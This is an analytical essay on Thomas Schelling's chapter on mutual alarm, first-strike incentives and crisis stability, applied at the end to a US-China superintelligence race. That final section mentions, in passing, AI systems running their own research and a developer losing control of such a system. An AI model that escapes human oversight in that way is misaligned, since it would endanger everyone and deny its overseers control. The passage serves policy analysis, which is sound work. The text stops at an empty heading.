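# Schelling's "dynamics of mutual alarm" and the AI race

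## What did Schelling mean by the dynamics of mutual alarm?

"The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm" is the sixth chapter of Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about how countries bargain with their power to hurt one another. Schelling was a Harvard economist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. In this chapter he argues that two countries can end up in a war neither wants because one fears attack and takes precautions, and its rival mistakes these for preparations to attack and takes precautions of its own. He uses "mutual alarm" only as a title and never defines it, but the name fits this process. Whether the process ends in war depends, he argues, on weapons, geography and military plans, and above all on how much a country gains by striking first. His ideas about stability helped shape nuclear arms control. Analysts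 now also apply them to cyber weapons and artificial intelligence, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on his legacy.

The chapter grew out of the fear of a surprise missile attack. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. Schelling recalls on page 232 that nobody doubted American bombers could devastate the Soviet Union if they got into the air. But they were crowded onto a small number of airfields, where a missile attack without warning might destroy them, and the threat of retaliation would not deter an attacker who could destroy the bombers first. The next year a disarmament conference in Geneva took up surprise attack and spent much of its effort on how to protect weapons rather than civilians. Schelling thought this odd but sound, and on page 234 he compares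 it to a city with only a few bulletproof vests, which should probably give them to the police.

### The railways of 1914

Schelling begins with the First World War. By 1914 the continental powers relied on reservists, which gave them armies several times larger than they could afford to keep in peacetime. Railways could carry these men, their horses and their supplies to the frontier within days. Mobilization, the move from a peacetime state to readiness for war, had become a huge scheduling task that included details such as the ratio of hay to horses and the return of empty wagons for the next load.

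Mobilization was designed for speed, because the army that reached the frontier first could exploit the other's unreadiness. This meant nobody could safely pause. If the trains stopped, men went hungry, reservists reported for duty with nowhere to go, and momentum was lost. Schelling judges on page 222 that stopping halfway was worse than mobilizing slowly, which was itself dangerous. An army also prepared to meet an attack in the same way it prepared to launch one, so a foreign general staff watching the trains could not tell which it was doing.

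Russia's choice in July 1914 illustrates the trap. The Tsar wanted to move against Austria quickly enough to keep it from defeating Serbia and then turning to face Russia. His army had a plan for partial mobilization, on the southern front only, and a plan for full mobilization, directed mainly at Germany. Full mobilization was the prudent course if Germany might attack, but it would threaten Germany and might bring on the German mobilization that Russia feared. Partial mobilization would not threaten Germany, but it would leave Russia exposed to a German attack, because the two plans used the railways differently and the army could not switch from one to the other midway.

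Schelling took much of this from a popular history by Ludwig Reiners, and he writes in his preface (p. xv) that his historical examples are usually "illustration, not evidence." That caution matters here because, as the historian Francis Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, later scholars have challenged the view that timetables drove Europe to war.

Schelling writes on page 223 that if the countries of 1914 had been islands, each with a hundred miles of rough water between it and its most worrisome enemy, the technology of the time would have favored the defender. An invader would have needed days to load his ships, submarines could have caught them on the way, and troops who landed would have depended on calm seas for supplies. A government in doubt could have waited or partly mobilized, because a few days' delay would have done it little harm and its coastal guns would not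 have threatened anyone across the water. The same suspicion between governments would therefore have been far less dangerous.

Schelling is less sure of this than the passage suggests. In a footnote on page 245, he concedes that his claim about islands is a factual one and could be wrong about either the facts or how people would perceive them. Governments and publics do misjudge which side a technology favors. Many Germans in the 1840s expected railways to make a French invasion impossible, but in 1859 Napoleon III used railways to mount an offensive in Italy faster than the first Napoleon could have attempted.

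Where speed does favor the attacker, a government can reason its way into a war it would rather avoid. Around 1900 a Colonel Maude wrote, in an introduction to Clausewitz's *On War*, that a statesman who sees war as inevitable and hesitates to strike first commits a crime against his country. On page 224 Schelling considers instead a statesman who sees war as possible but not inevitable. This statesman knows that his forces are ready only if he uses them quickly, and that his enemy faces the same problem. Schelling asks what he is guilty of if he hesitates, and answers only that he is "in an awful position," one that his enemy has equal reason to deplore.

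### Precautions and haste

Nuclear forces could repeat this pattern much faster, but Schelling does not think every precaution is as ambiguous as a troop train. An air force that stops its training flights and readies as many bombers as it can is threatening heavier retaliation if the enemy attacks, but it would do the same just before its own attack. Dispersal is less ambiguous. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the press widely reported that American bombers had moved to alternate airfields. Spreading the bombers over more bases made them a harder target but no more able to start a war, and perhaps slightly less able, since a scattered force is harder to coordinate and easier to watch.

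So a crisis in which both sides mobilize need not grow more dangerous. If each side makes its own forces harder to destroy, the situation will look more hostile, but each will have less to gain from a sudden attack (pp. 226–227). Mutual alarm becomes dangerous when the available precautions increase the gain from going first or the risk of waiting.

Schelling calls that gain the "premium on haste." Later writers call it the first-strike advantage, meaning how much better a country fares in a war it starts than in one the enemy starts. On page 227 he describes this premium as "the greatest piece of mischief" that anyone can introduce into military forces, and he doubts that a false alarm could set off a full-scale war without it. A government that loses nothing by waiting an hour can use the hour to find out what happened. If it might lose its whole striking force in that hour, it has a motive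 to preempt, meaning to attack because it believes the enemy is about to. It also knows that the enemy feels the same pressure and so has a reason to preempt the preemption, and so on without end.

He had worked out much of this six years earlier in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), an article about novels in which nuclear war starts by accident. He objected that decisions, not accidents, cause wars. The remedy is therefore both to prevent accidents and to relieve the pressure on whoever has to decide what an accident means.

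The article also raises a problem for deterrence, which discourages an attack by making its consequences frightening. An enemy considering war in cold blood thinks about the retaliation he would suffer, but one who believes that an attack on him is imminent also thinks about what happens if he holds back. The more damage the United States could do by striking first, the more likely he may be to see striking at once as the cautious course. A capacity for surprise attack can thus provoke the decision to attack that a capacity for retaliation is meant to prevent. On page 230 of the book, Schelling accordingly says that starting a war must look bad to the enemy even as insurance against a worse war that he expects anyway.

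### Readiness that does not keep

Much of the chapter concerns forces that can get ready but cannot stay ready. The clearest example is bombers (pages 236 and 237). When warning comes, they must take off or risk destruction on the ground. Once in the air, they should fly toward their targets, because circling wastes fuel they will need if the war is real. If the alarm proves false, commanders can recall them, but they land short of fuel, with tired crews and out of step with one another. The force is then more vulnerable and less ready to fight than if it had never left. A commander who knows this may keep the bombers on the ground when they ought to go. If they are already in the air, he may find it easier to go on with the war than to call it off, because they are in a better position than they will be the next day. Schelling assumed that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American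 bomber force, had taken steps against the problem, but he stressed that such steps cost money and must be planned while the aircraft and runways are still being designed.

Early missiles could have created the same bind. They burned refrigerated liquid fuel, which took from fifteen minutes to an hour to load and could not stay in the missile indefinitely. Fueling a missile meant gambling that the crisis would reach its decisive point before the fuel dissipated or the missile broke down. Once its missiles were fueled, a government would feel pushed toward war while they were still usable, and a government that foresaw this might leave them unfueled and defenseless. Solid-fuel missiles, which can stand ready for long periods, replaced the liquid-fuel ones before the problem became acute.

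The longest example, on pages 239 to 243, is civil defense, which involves no weapons. Shelters protect people best if they are inside before the war begins, so a government that takes civil defense seriously has to send them in while war is still only a possibility. To the other side this may look like the last step before an attack, since a country about to strike would also want its population under cover. People also cannot stay in shelters for long. If no war has come after two or three weeks, the government must either bring them out, perhaps in the middle of the crisis, or settle the crisis while they are still protected. Schelling concludes that one of the best reasons to stock shelters for a long stay is to avoid needing a war soon because the public can no longer stand the wait. The United States had only a rudimentary shelter program when he wrote, but he thought the danger remained,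 because a frightened country could improvise a good deal of civil defense within a week, and its president would then be making these choices without a plan.

In each of these cases, the problem is time pressure. Schelling used Israel in the 1960s as a non-nuclear example. Its army consisted mostly of reservists, who made up so much of the labor force that the country could not keep them mobilized indefinitely. Once it had called them up, it had to choose between striking before its enemies had assembled and waiting to see whether both sides could stand down.

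Standing down can also be dangerous. Two countries on full alert may deter each other, but whichever relaxes first gives the other an opening. Schelling argued in 1960 that they would need a quick way to negotiate standing down together. He doubted that leaders would handle such things well by instinct. On the brink of war, he writes on page 244 of the book, "every decision-maker would be inexperienced." In 1914 the only people who had thought about mobilization beforehand were those responsible for winning a war if it came, not those responsible for whether it came.

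### Strength and stability

From these cases Schelling draws the distinction that organizes the chapter, between strength, which can be measured by counting weapons, and stability, which is the safety of waiting, or "the absence of a premium on jumping the gun" (p. 235). If one airplane can destroy 45 on an airfield, catching the enemy's planes on the ground may decide the war, while having more planes than the enemy is only a modest advantage. Two evenly matched air forces of this kind would be in great danger from each other, though counting their aircraft would not reveal it.

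He adds that stability has to hold over time, so it depends both on what would happen if either side attacked today and on how that would change as both sides go on alert. Strategists later used the term "crisis stability" for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, counts stability among the most important ideas in Cold War nuclear strategy and arms control, though *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* observes that the idea's proponents never settled on one definition.

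On pages 228 and 229, Schelling compares two ways a country can make sure it is able to retaliate. It can rely on radar and satellites to detect an attack, and launch its missiles and bombers before the enemy's weapons land. Or it can build forces that survive the attack, such as submarines and missiles in hardened underground silos. Both may deter a deliberate attack, and up to a point a country can spend money on one instead of the other. They differ when an alarm sounds and nobody is sure that it is real. A country that depends on warning has perhaps fifteen minutes to decide whether to risk starting a war by mistake or risk losing its means of retaliation. A country whose forces can survive an attack can wait for better evidence. Its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty launch and can also wait, which Schelling calls double security.

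Survivable forces also look less like instruments of attack. Schelling's example, on page 246, is the Polaris submarine, which was expensive because it was built to stay hidden. If Polaris missiles can be counted on to survive a surprise attack, a country that wants to be sure of retaliating with 500 missiles needs about 500. If a surprise attack would destroy half of some cheaper, more exposed type, the country needs 1,000 of them, and its enemy then faces 1,000 missiles that could strike first. Two governments that each want only to be able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate (a second-strike capability) may therefore frighten each other badly if they buy the vulnerable kind.

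This makes Schelling wary of disarmament as a cure for accidental war. Fewer weapons might mean fewer accidents, but a small, exposed force makes both its owner and the enemy nervous. He argues on pages 231 and 232 that a country with weapons to spare can use extra locks, double checks and slow procedures, because it does not matter if a few weapons fail to fire. He admits that this does not settle the question of disarmament. He also thinks the problem would remain even in a world without weapons, since countries could race to rearm.

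Schelling's practical conclusion is the rule "When in doubt, wait" (p. 246), which reverses Colonel Maude's. The rule rests on military conditions rather than good character. A government can safely follow it if its weapons do not have to be launched first to escape destruction, if the same is true of its enemy's weapons, and if each side knows this about the other. Without those conditions, a leader who waits may lose.

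By the mid-1960s Schelling thought that the superpowers had come much closer to meeting them. He gave most of the credit to less vulnerable weapons and some to official recognition of the problem, and he thought the two governments were perhaps also beginning to understand each other. He wrote that during the Cuban crisis the Soviet Union "apparently abstained" from drastic alert measures, possibly to avoid making matters worse, but he offered no Soviet evidence about the motive. He also warned that the problem would not stay solved by itself. Large missile defenses, for example, could steady a crisis if they shielded missiles, but could make a first strike more tempting if they shielded cities against whatever retaliation survived it.

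Schelling calls the hotline between Washington and Moscow, a teletype link set up after the Cuban crisis, "not a great idea, just a good one" (chapter 7, p. 262). He finds a precedent in Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, whose army was marching out of Persia with a Persian escort. Each force watched the other's movements and grew more suspicious. The Greek commander asked for a meeting, explaining that people who fear each other sometimes strike first and do terrible harm to others who never meant them any. The Persians used the contact to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling concludes that distrust can be safe even if trust never replaces it. Secure forces let rivals keep distrusting each other without having to act on it.

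### The uses of danger

Schelling thought there could be too much stability. If small wars could never grow into large ones, he notes on page 247, governments might start more of them. People who like to squabble may sit more quietly in a canoe than in a rowboat, because a canoe tips over more easily. He sets the point aside after a few sentences because too little stability is the likelier danger.

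His other, more fundamental qualification concerns the use of bombers as a signal. Some strategists regretted the loss of bombers as the main deterrent, because a president could send them up in a crisis to show that he was prepared to fight. Schelling grants on page 238 that they could be right. But a show of readiness impresses an opponent only if it involves some sacrifice or risk, so bombers that can take off noisily and land again in perfect safety prove very little. The displays that work are probably the dangerous ones, and Schelling concludes that "We cannot have it both ways."

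Elsewhere in the same book, Schelling recommends using the danger. Chapter 3, "The Manipulation of Risk," is about how a country can press an opponent by raising the chance of a war that neither would choose. In July 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening the Western position in West Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling similarly argued that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk, not to win the battle. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds that this memo conflicts with *Strategy and Arms Control*, the book on preventing unwanted war that Schelling was writing with Morton Halperin at about the same time. The essay also traces the graduated bombing of North Vietnam in part to his ideas, which reached the government through his friend John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official. In his own preface, dated November 1965, Schelling says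 he was not yet sure whether he approved of that bombing.

Paul Nitze, another Pentagon official, saw a danger in the Berlin proposal. If the Americans fired three weapons as a signal, the Soviets might fire six and the Americans twelve, and eventually one side would stop signaling and strike first to gain the advantage. The logic of Schelling's own chapter 6 supports this objection to his advice. Schelling was not the only strategist drawn to both approaches. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, found that the same people were drawn to both, often at the same time.

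The charge is fair when applied to the policies, because deliberately raising the risk of war also gives a frightened opponent more reason to strike first. It is less fair to say that Schelling overlooked the conflict. He wrote in his preface that "interesting principles almost always conflict," and he states this conflict outright in the passage on bombers, though he never offers a way to decide how much danger a threat is worth. According to the essay, he and his colleagues kept both ideas because of American commitments abroad. Washington had promised to defend Western Europe, as well as West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, against larger conventional armies. If nuclear war was plainly suicidal for both sides, a promise to start one over Berlin was hard to believe unless the crisis carried some risk of escalating out of control.

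## When does fear of attack become a reason to attack first?

*Arms and Influence* explains the pressure to strike first mostly through examples. Schelling (1960) had already worked out the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Its ninth chapter, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack," opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would gladly let him. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on.

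Schelling suspected that this chain could turn each side's slight temptation to strike first, too weak to cause an attack by itself, into a strong one. The temptation might grow as each side allowed for the other's fear, and then for the other's fear of that fear. He asked whether this could happen to two people who reason correctly and both prefer peace, and found that in his simplest models it cannot.

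### Why fear of fear may add nothing

Schelling first tried giving each link in the chain its own probability: the chance that the burglar wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks the householder wants to, and so on. This failed because each probability was a new guess that didn't follow from the earlier ones.

So he cut the chain short by giving each player a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and assuming that both players knew both chances (pp. 209–216). Peace scores 1 for each player, a surprise attack on a rival who is holding back scores 0.5, a simultaneous attack scores 0, and the victim of a surprise attack scores −0.5. Suppose each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking without reason. Holding back is then worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, and the danger from each side stays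 at 20 percent. If the chance is 80 percent, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Below 50 percent, the players' fear of each other adds nothing to the danger, and above 50 percent war is certain. Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when he let the players move in turn.

The two men on the stairs can reason the same way. Suppose the chance that the burglar simply wants to shoot is too low to make the householder fire in self-defense, the same is true in reverse, and both men know this. Then neither has to fear a preemptive shot, so further guesses about what the other is thinking give neither a reason to fire. This conclusion depends heavily on what both men know. Schelling assumed that knowledge to avoid an endless series of guesses about guesses, but a government in a crisis rarely knows how likely its rival is to attack, or how likely the rival thinks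 the government itself is to attack. The chain of "he thinks that I think" is therefore not enough to start a war by itself, though real doubt about what the rival wants may be.

### The tipping point

The point at which fear of attack becomes a reason to attack first depends on how much a country loses by attacking wrongly and by waiting wrongly. Schelling gives a general formula in a footnote on page 215, which is easier to follow with losses than with scores. If peace brings no loss, a country loses *a* when it strikes first, *c* when both strike at once, and *b* when its rival strikes first, where *a* < *c* < *b*.

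This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and otherwise prefers to act first. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates the same structure with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts they will catch the stag and eat well, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself. (The prisoner's dilemma is harsher, because there each side does better by not cooperating even when it trusts the other to cooperate.)

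Let *p* be the chance that the rival will strike. A country that waits loses *b* if the rival strikes and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is *pb*. If it strikes, its average loss is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*. Striking therefore has the smaller average loss when *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b* − *c*). In this formula, *a* is the loss from attacking a rival who would have held back, and *b* − *c* is the extra loss from waiting, rather than striking too, when the rival attacks.

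Two invented sets of costs show how far the tipping point can move.

| | Exposed forces | Secure forces |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of striking first (*a*) | 20 | 95 |
| Cost of striking at the same moment (*c*) | 60 | 97 |
| Cost of suffering the first blow (*b*) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of attack above which striking costs less | 33% | 97% |

When forces are exposed, a first strike destroys most of what the rival could have used to retaliate, so the attacker loses only 20. A country that waits and is attacked loses 40 more than if it had fired at the same time. Attacking therefore becomes the better choice once the chance of being attacked passes one in three, so a government could rationally start a war while believing that its rival would probably not have attacked.

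When forces are secure, enough of the rival's weapons survive a first strike to do nearly as much damage as if the rival had fired first. A government loses 95 if it attacks by mistake and 3 if it waits by mistake, so it should wait unless it is about 97 percent sure that an attack is coming.

The rival's secure weapons make *a* large, while a country's own secure weapons keep *b* − *c* small. In a footnote that begins on page 214, Schelling therefore concludes that each side has a selfish interest in the safety of the other's forces. A country may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

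Jervis adds that a secure state can choose after its rival does, instead of having to choose at the same time.

### How alarm can feed on itself

Schelling found ways for fear to compound, but none of them involves one person calmly choosing the better of two options. If the householder shoots from nerves rather than calculation, then the more dangerous the burglar looks, the likelier the householder is to fire. The burglar sees this, grows more nervous and looks more dangerous still. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly even if every member is rational, because each member will support an attack at a different level of threat, and more of them vote to attack as the threat grows.

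For nuclear weapons, the most important case was the warning system (pp. 220–225), which can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. On a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly demand less proof before it responds, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch on a false alarm. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival may demand less proof too, and so on. But Schelling notes that if the rival's greater alertness also makes it much harder to surprise, an attack launched by mistake will go worse for the attacker, and the right response may be to demand more proof.

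Both governments would be better off with less sensitive systems. In Schelling's model, if the two are equally likely to attack deliberately and can only agree on identical systems, the best bargain is for neither to have a warning system. He saw little hope of enforcing such a deal. An inspector can examine radars but not how long a commander will wait to be sure, and there might be no proof of cheating until war broke out.

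A simple example, invented for this report, shows how strong the feedback could be. Suppose each country's chance of attacking is a base rate *s*, which would exist even if the other country posed no threat, plus a fraction *r* of the other country's chance. Both chances then settle at *s*/(1 − *r*). If the base rate is 2 percent, that is 4 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 20 percent when *r* is 0.9.

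At *r* = 0.95 the figure is 40 percent, which is past the tipping point for the exposed forces in the table. Nerves and false alarms would then have given two calculating governments a sound reason to attack. For the secure forces, 40 percent is far below the tipping point, and *r* would probably be lower too, because their owners can wait more safely.

### Preemption, prevention and the security dilemma

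The argument so far concerns preemptive attack, on an enemy who seems about to strike. A government launches a preventive attack because it expects the enemy to become too strong later. Strategists often conflate the two, but waiting affects them in opposite ways. It lets a government that fears an attack tomorrow find out whether the fear was justified, but it weakens a government that fears its own decline. Secure forces reduce the motive for preventive attack only if the government expects them to stay secure as its rival grows. Jervis quotes Bismarck calling preventive war suicide from fear of death, but also saying that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

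Mutual alarm is also narrower than the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. In one of Jervis's examples, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its sea lanes open, but such a navy was bound to threaten any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Such a dilemma can last for decades without giving any state a reason to attack immediately.

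Jervis separates two things people mean when they say the attacker has the advantage. One is that a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defense, which encourages arms races. The other is that, with the weapons already in place, attacking works better than waiting to be attacked, which makes crises dangerous. He cites Schelling's chapter on surprise attack for this second point. A country can therefore be in an expensive arms race and still be quite safe in a crisis, if neither side's weapons can destroy the other side's weapons.

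### The dispute over 1914

Supporters and critics of the theory both cite July 1914. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Van Evera argues that the crisis fits the theory well if one looks at what governments believed rather than at the facts. They believed that conquest was easy and that whoever moved first would have a large advantage. They had already acted on these beliefs when the war proved them wrong.

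Russia thought that it could mobilize in secret and that even a small lead would be a large advantage. It ordered its first preparations at 4:10 p.m. on July 25, before Austria's deadline to Serbia had expired. It ordered general mobilization on July 30, partly because its foreign minister, Sazonov, feared that Germany would otherwise complete its own preparations in secret, and partly because of false reports that Germany was already mobilizing. The Russians did not know that the German plan began with a surprise attack on Belgium, which meant that Germany could not mobilize without going to war. Diplomats were still discussing a compromise under which Austria would halt in Belgrade, and the British government and the Kaiser had endorsed it.

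Jervis compares the war on land with the war at sea. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it hopeless to attack a fleet in its harbor, so when war began each navy prepared to defend itself. Governments that hurried to act on land were willing to wait at sea, though they were just as suspicious of one another there, which is roughly what Schelling's imaginary islands would lead one to expect.

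Critics think this account overstates the role of military machinery. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, most historians now believe the First World War resulted from a deliberate political process, and that mobilization schedules and technology did not determine the outcome by themselves. Trachtenberg, whom the essay quotes, says strategists such as Schelling drew the wrong lessons from 1914 when they concluded that generals needed close supervision and that events had spun out of control. He would rather ask what governments should have done politically, in July 1914 and in the years before.

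The essay makes a similar point about Pearl Harbor, the other disaster that worried American strategists in the 1950s. The raid surprised the fleet, but Washington had been demanding that Japan give up its gains in China and Southeast Asia, and both sides understood that this made war very likely.

These accounts of 1914 are easier to reconcile than their disagreement suggests. When Sazonov learned of Austria's ultimatum on July 24, he exclaimed that it meant a European war. That was a political judgment, and he made it before Russia had taken any military step. In terms of the assurance game, he believed *p* was high for political reasons, and his belief in the value of moving first made the tipping point low.

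Van Evera's evidence explains well why Russia hurried. It is weaker on whether a slower crisis would have ended in peace. That depended on what Berlin and Vienna were willing to accept, and the critics are more convincing on this point. The case does not show that governments content with peace frightened one another into war.

### Does it matter that preemptive wars are rare?

Dan Reiter, another political scientist, subtitled a 1995 article "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen." According to the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, he counted only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

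Other counts are higher, mainly because they include more kinds of war. Van Evera lists seven major wars since 1740, including all three of Reiter's, that plausibly grew out of a real or imagined first-move advantage. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, coded 79 major interstate wars and classed 29 percent as pre-emptive or preventive. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, tested the broader claim that war is more likely when attack is easier and found mixed support.

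Even the cases on Reiter's short list involve little mutual alarm. In 1967 Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, told the prime minister that the Egyptians were "anxious to get in the first blow" and that Israel should strike before they did. This is a textbook case of preemption, but Dayan was not saying that Egypt would attack out of fear of Israel.

In October 1950, General MacArthur's army was advancing through Korea toward the Chinese border in two columns separated by a mountain range, which left it badly exposed to a surprise attack. Mao had planned to hold a defensive line, but when he saw the opening, he decided to draw the Americans farther north and ambush them. China almost stopped issuing warnings and released 27 wounded prisoners to appear weak. American officials had already taken the earlier warnings for a bluff, and the attack on November 26 caught them unprepared.

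The problem in Korea was that the Americans were not alarmed enough. A clear ultimatum might have stopped them, but it would also have given away the surprise China needed. Van Evera considers this kind of concealment the worst effect of a first-strike advantage, worse than preemption. He found only one historical example, and a weak one, of what Schelling's chapter describes, a state attacking because it thought its enemy was afraid of it. He observes that leaders often expect an attack but seldom attribute it to the enemy's fear of their own intentions.

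That finding counts heavily against the chain of "he thinks that I think" as a description of how leaders reason. It is weaker evidence against the process in *Arms and Influence*, which does not require leaders to reason this way. A general who never imagines that anyone could be afraid of him will read a rival's precautions as hostility and take precautions of his own. False alarms can make this worse. According to Van Evera, false news of Prussian mobilization contributed to France's decision to mobilize in 1870, and false reports about Germany played a similar role in Russia in 1914.

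The theory itself gives some reason to expect few preemptive wars. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, the advantage of striking first seldom outweighs the losses from war, so *a* in the assurance game is usually large. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Preemptive Strike*, leaders are seldom certain enough that an attack is coming, so *p* is usually too low. If both are right, most crises never come near the tipping point.

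Another possible explanation is that leaders saw the danger and stepped back, but the evidence for this is mixed. The superpowers spent heavily on weapons that could survive an attack, and in 1941 Stalin left his border fortifications unmanned so as not to provoke Hitler, which made the German invasion easier. But Van Evera looked for states that had become unusually cautious because the advantage of striking first made them afraid, and he says that examples are hard to find. He also notes that during the Cold War both superpowers secretly adopted plans to launch their nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, which suggests that they had not fully accepted Schelling's lesson.

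A count of wars cannot show whether an expected gain from moving first makes war more likely, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. A proper test would compare crises in which leaders thought they could gain a lot by moving first with crises in which they did not, and see which more often led to war. Van Evera judged that collecting the data would take many years, so he tested the theory on three well-documented cases instead, all of which ended in war. The rarity of preemptive war is good evidence that alarm seldom leads to an attack, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous a crisis would be if both sides had exposed forces and good reason to expect the worst.

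## Does the AI race give the United States or China a reason to strike first?

Schelling comes closest to the AI case late in his chapter, where he asks how two countries would behave after giving up their weapons. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) excerpts the passage. He thought disarmament would only slow a war down. The United States made almost all the munitions its forces used in the Second World War after the war began in September 1939. Two nuclear powers that had disarmed would each watch how quickly the other could rebuild. If one believed that a crash program would give it a few dozen megatons first, it would expect to dominate.

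The main targets in such a world would be the facilities that make the bombs. Schelling compares them to the king in chess, and notes that commandos, saboteurs or ordinary explosives might be enough to destroy them. A country could win without defeating the enemy's defenses if it protected its own means of rearming, wrecked the enemy's and rearmed first.

Some analysts expect something close to this from a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), with data centers in place of bomb factories. The comparison is this report's own. An important difference is that Schelling's two countries have no nuclear weapons left to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China would keep theirs throughout the race.

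### The case for attacking

The best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper makes four claims: superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over other states, rivals could see it coming, they could stop it by force, and attacking would be better than waiting.

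*Superintelligence Strategy* warns above all of an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a person. Even if research as a whole sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a small lead could become an unbeatable one. Rivals would also have reason to fear that the developer might lose control of such a system and endanger everyone, and a promise to use the technology peacefully would not ease that fear.

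Supporters of this argument often call such an attack preemption, but in the terms used earlier it is preventive.

### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons make a country very hard to dominate, so the claim that AI would bring decisive power depends largely on whether AI could remove that protection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find submarines and every mobile missile launcher, or make missile defenses good enough to stop retaliation. They also expect superintelligence to speed up military invention, so the most important weapon may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

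The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

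The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its forces at random. If missile defense became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake.

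Fearon draws on the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, where Schelling argues that nuclear weapons let a country devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea, with 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion. Enormous AI-driven growth would not change that, so Fearon sees little reason to panic about which country achieves it first.

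Fearon argues convincingly that AI would not guarantee a successful disarming strike, but his argument is less reassuring about the period before defenders adapt. He accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against current forces, and that the countermeasures could create new dangers. He still thinks a planned attack would be unlikely. He worries more about the problem Schelling described, an intense crisis in which each government fears that the other will strike first.

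Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues that leaders will also act on what they believe AI can do. If Beijing thought an American system was about to make China's missiles useless, it might attack even if Fearon was right. Mueller's example of strategic desperation is Japan in 1941, and Van Evera's evidence from 1914 supports the same point. But leaders would have to believe both that their deterrent was about to fail and that it, or something else, would still protect them from the consequences of attacking now, which is an unusual combination.

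### Could a rival see it coming?

Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter builds on Jervis's security dilemma, considers the long period of uncertainty before AGI more dangerous than AGI's arrival. Governments that cannot tell how far a rival has progressed may assume the worst. She therefore argues that faster development could be safer, as long as rivals can track it through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing in use.

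Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection, considers the speed itself dangerous. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and build diplomatic channels, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. The benefit Kreps describes comes mainly from openness, and she concedes that a state that opened up alone might be at a disadvantage. In a fast, secret race, governments would have to guess what their rivals were doing and would have less time to check.

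There may also be no single moment to detect. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, in some fields long before others. New discoveries will often need years of testing and manufacturing before they give a country much power. If he is right, no government will face an obvious last chance to stop its rival.

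In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answer that the start of an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. But the threshold may be hard to see from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI coding agents already do so much of the work of building AI that the early stages of the recursion are arguably under way. A foreign intelligence agency would have to work out when developers had gone from using AI heavily in research to running research without people.

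### Could an attack work, and would it be worth the risk?

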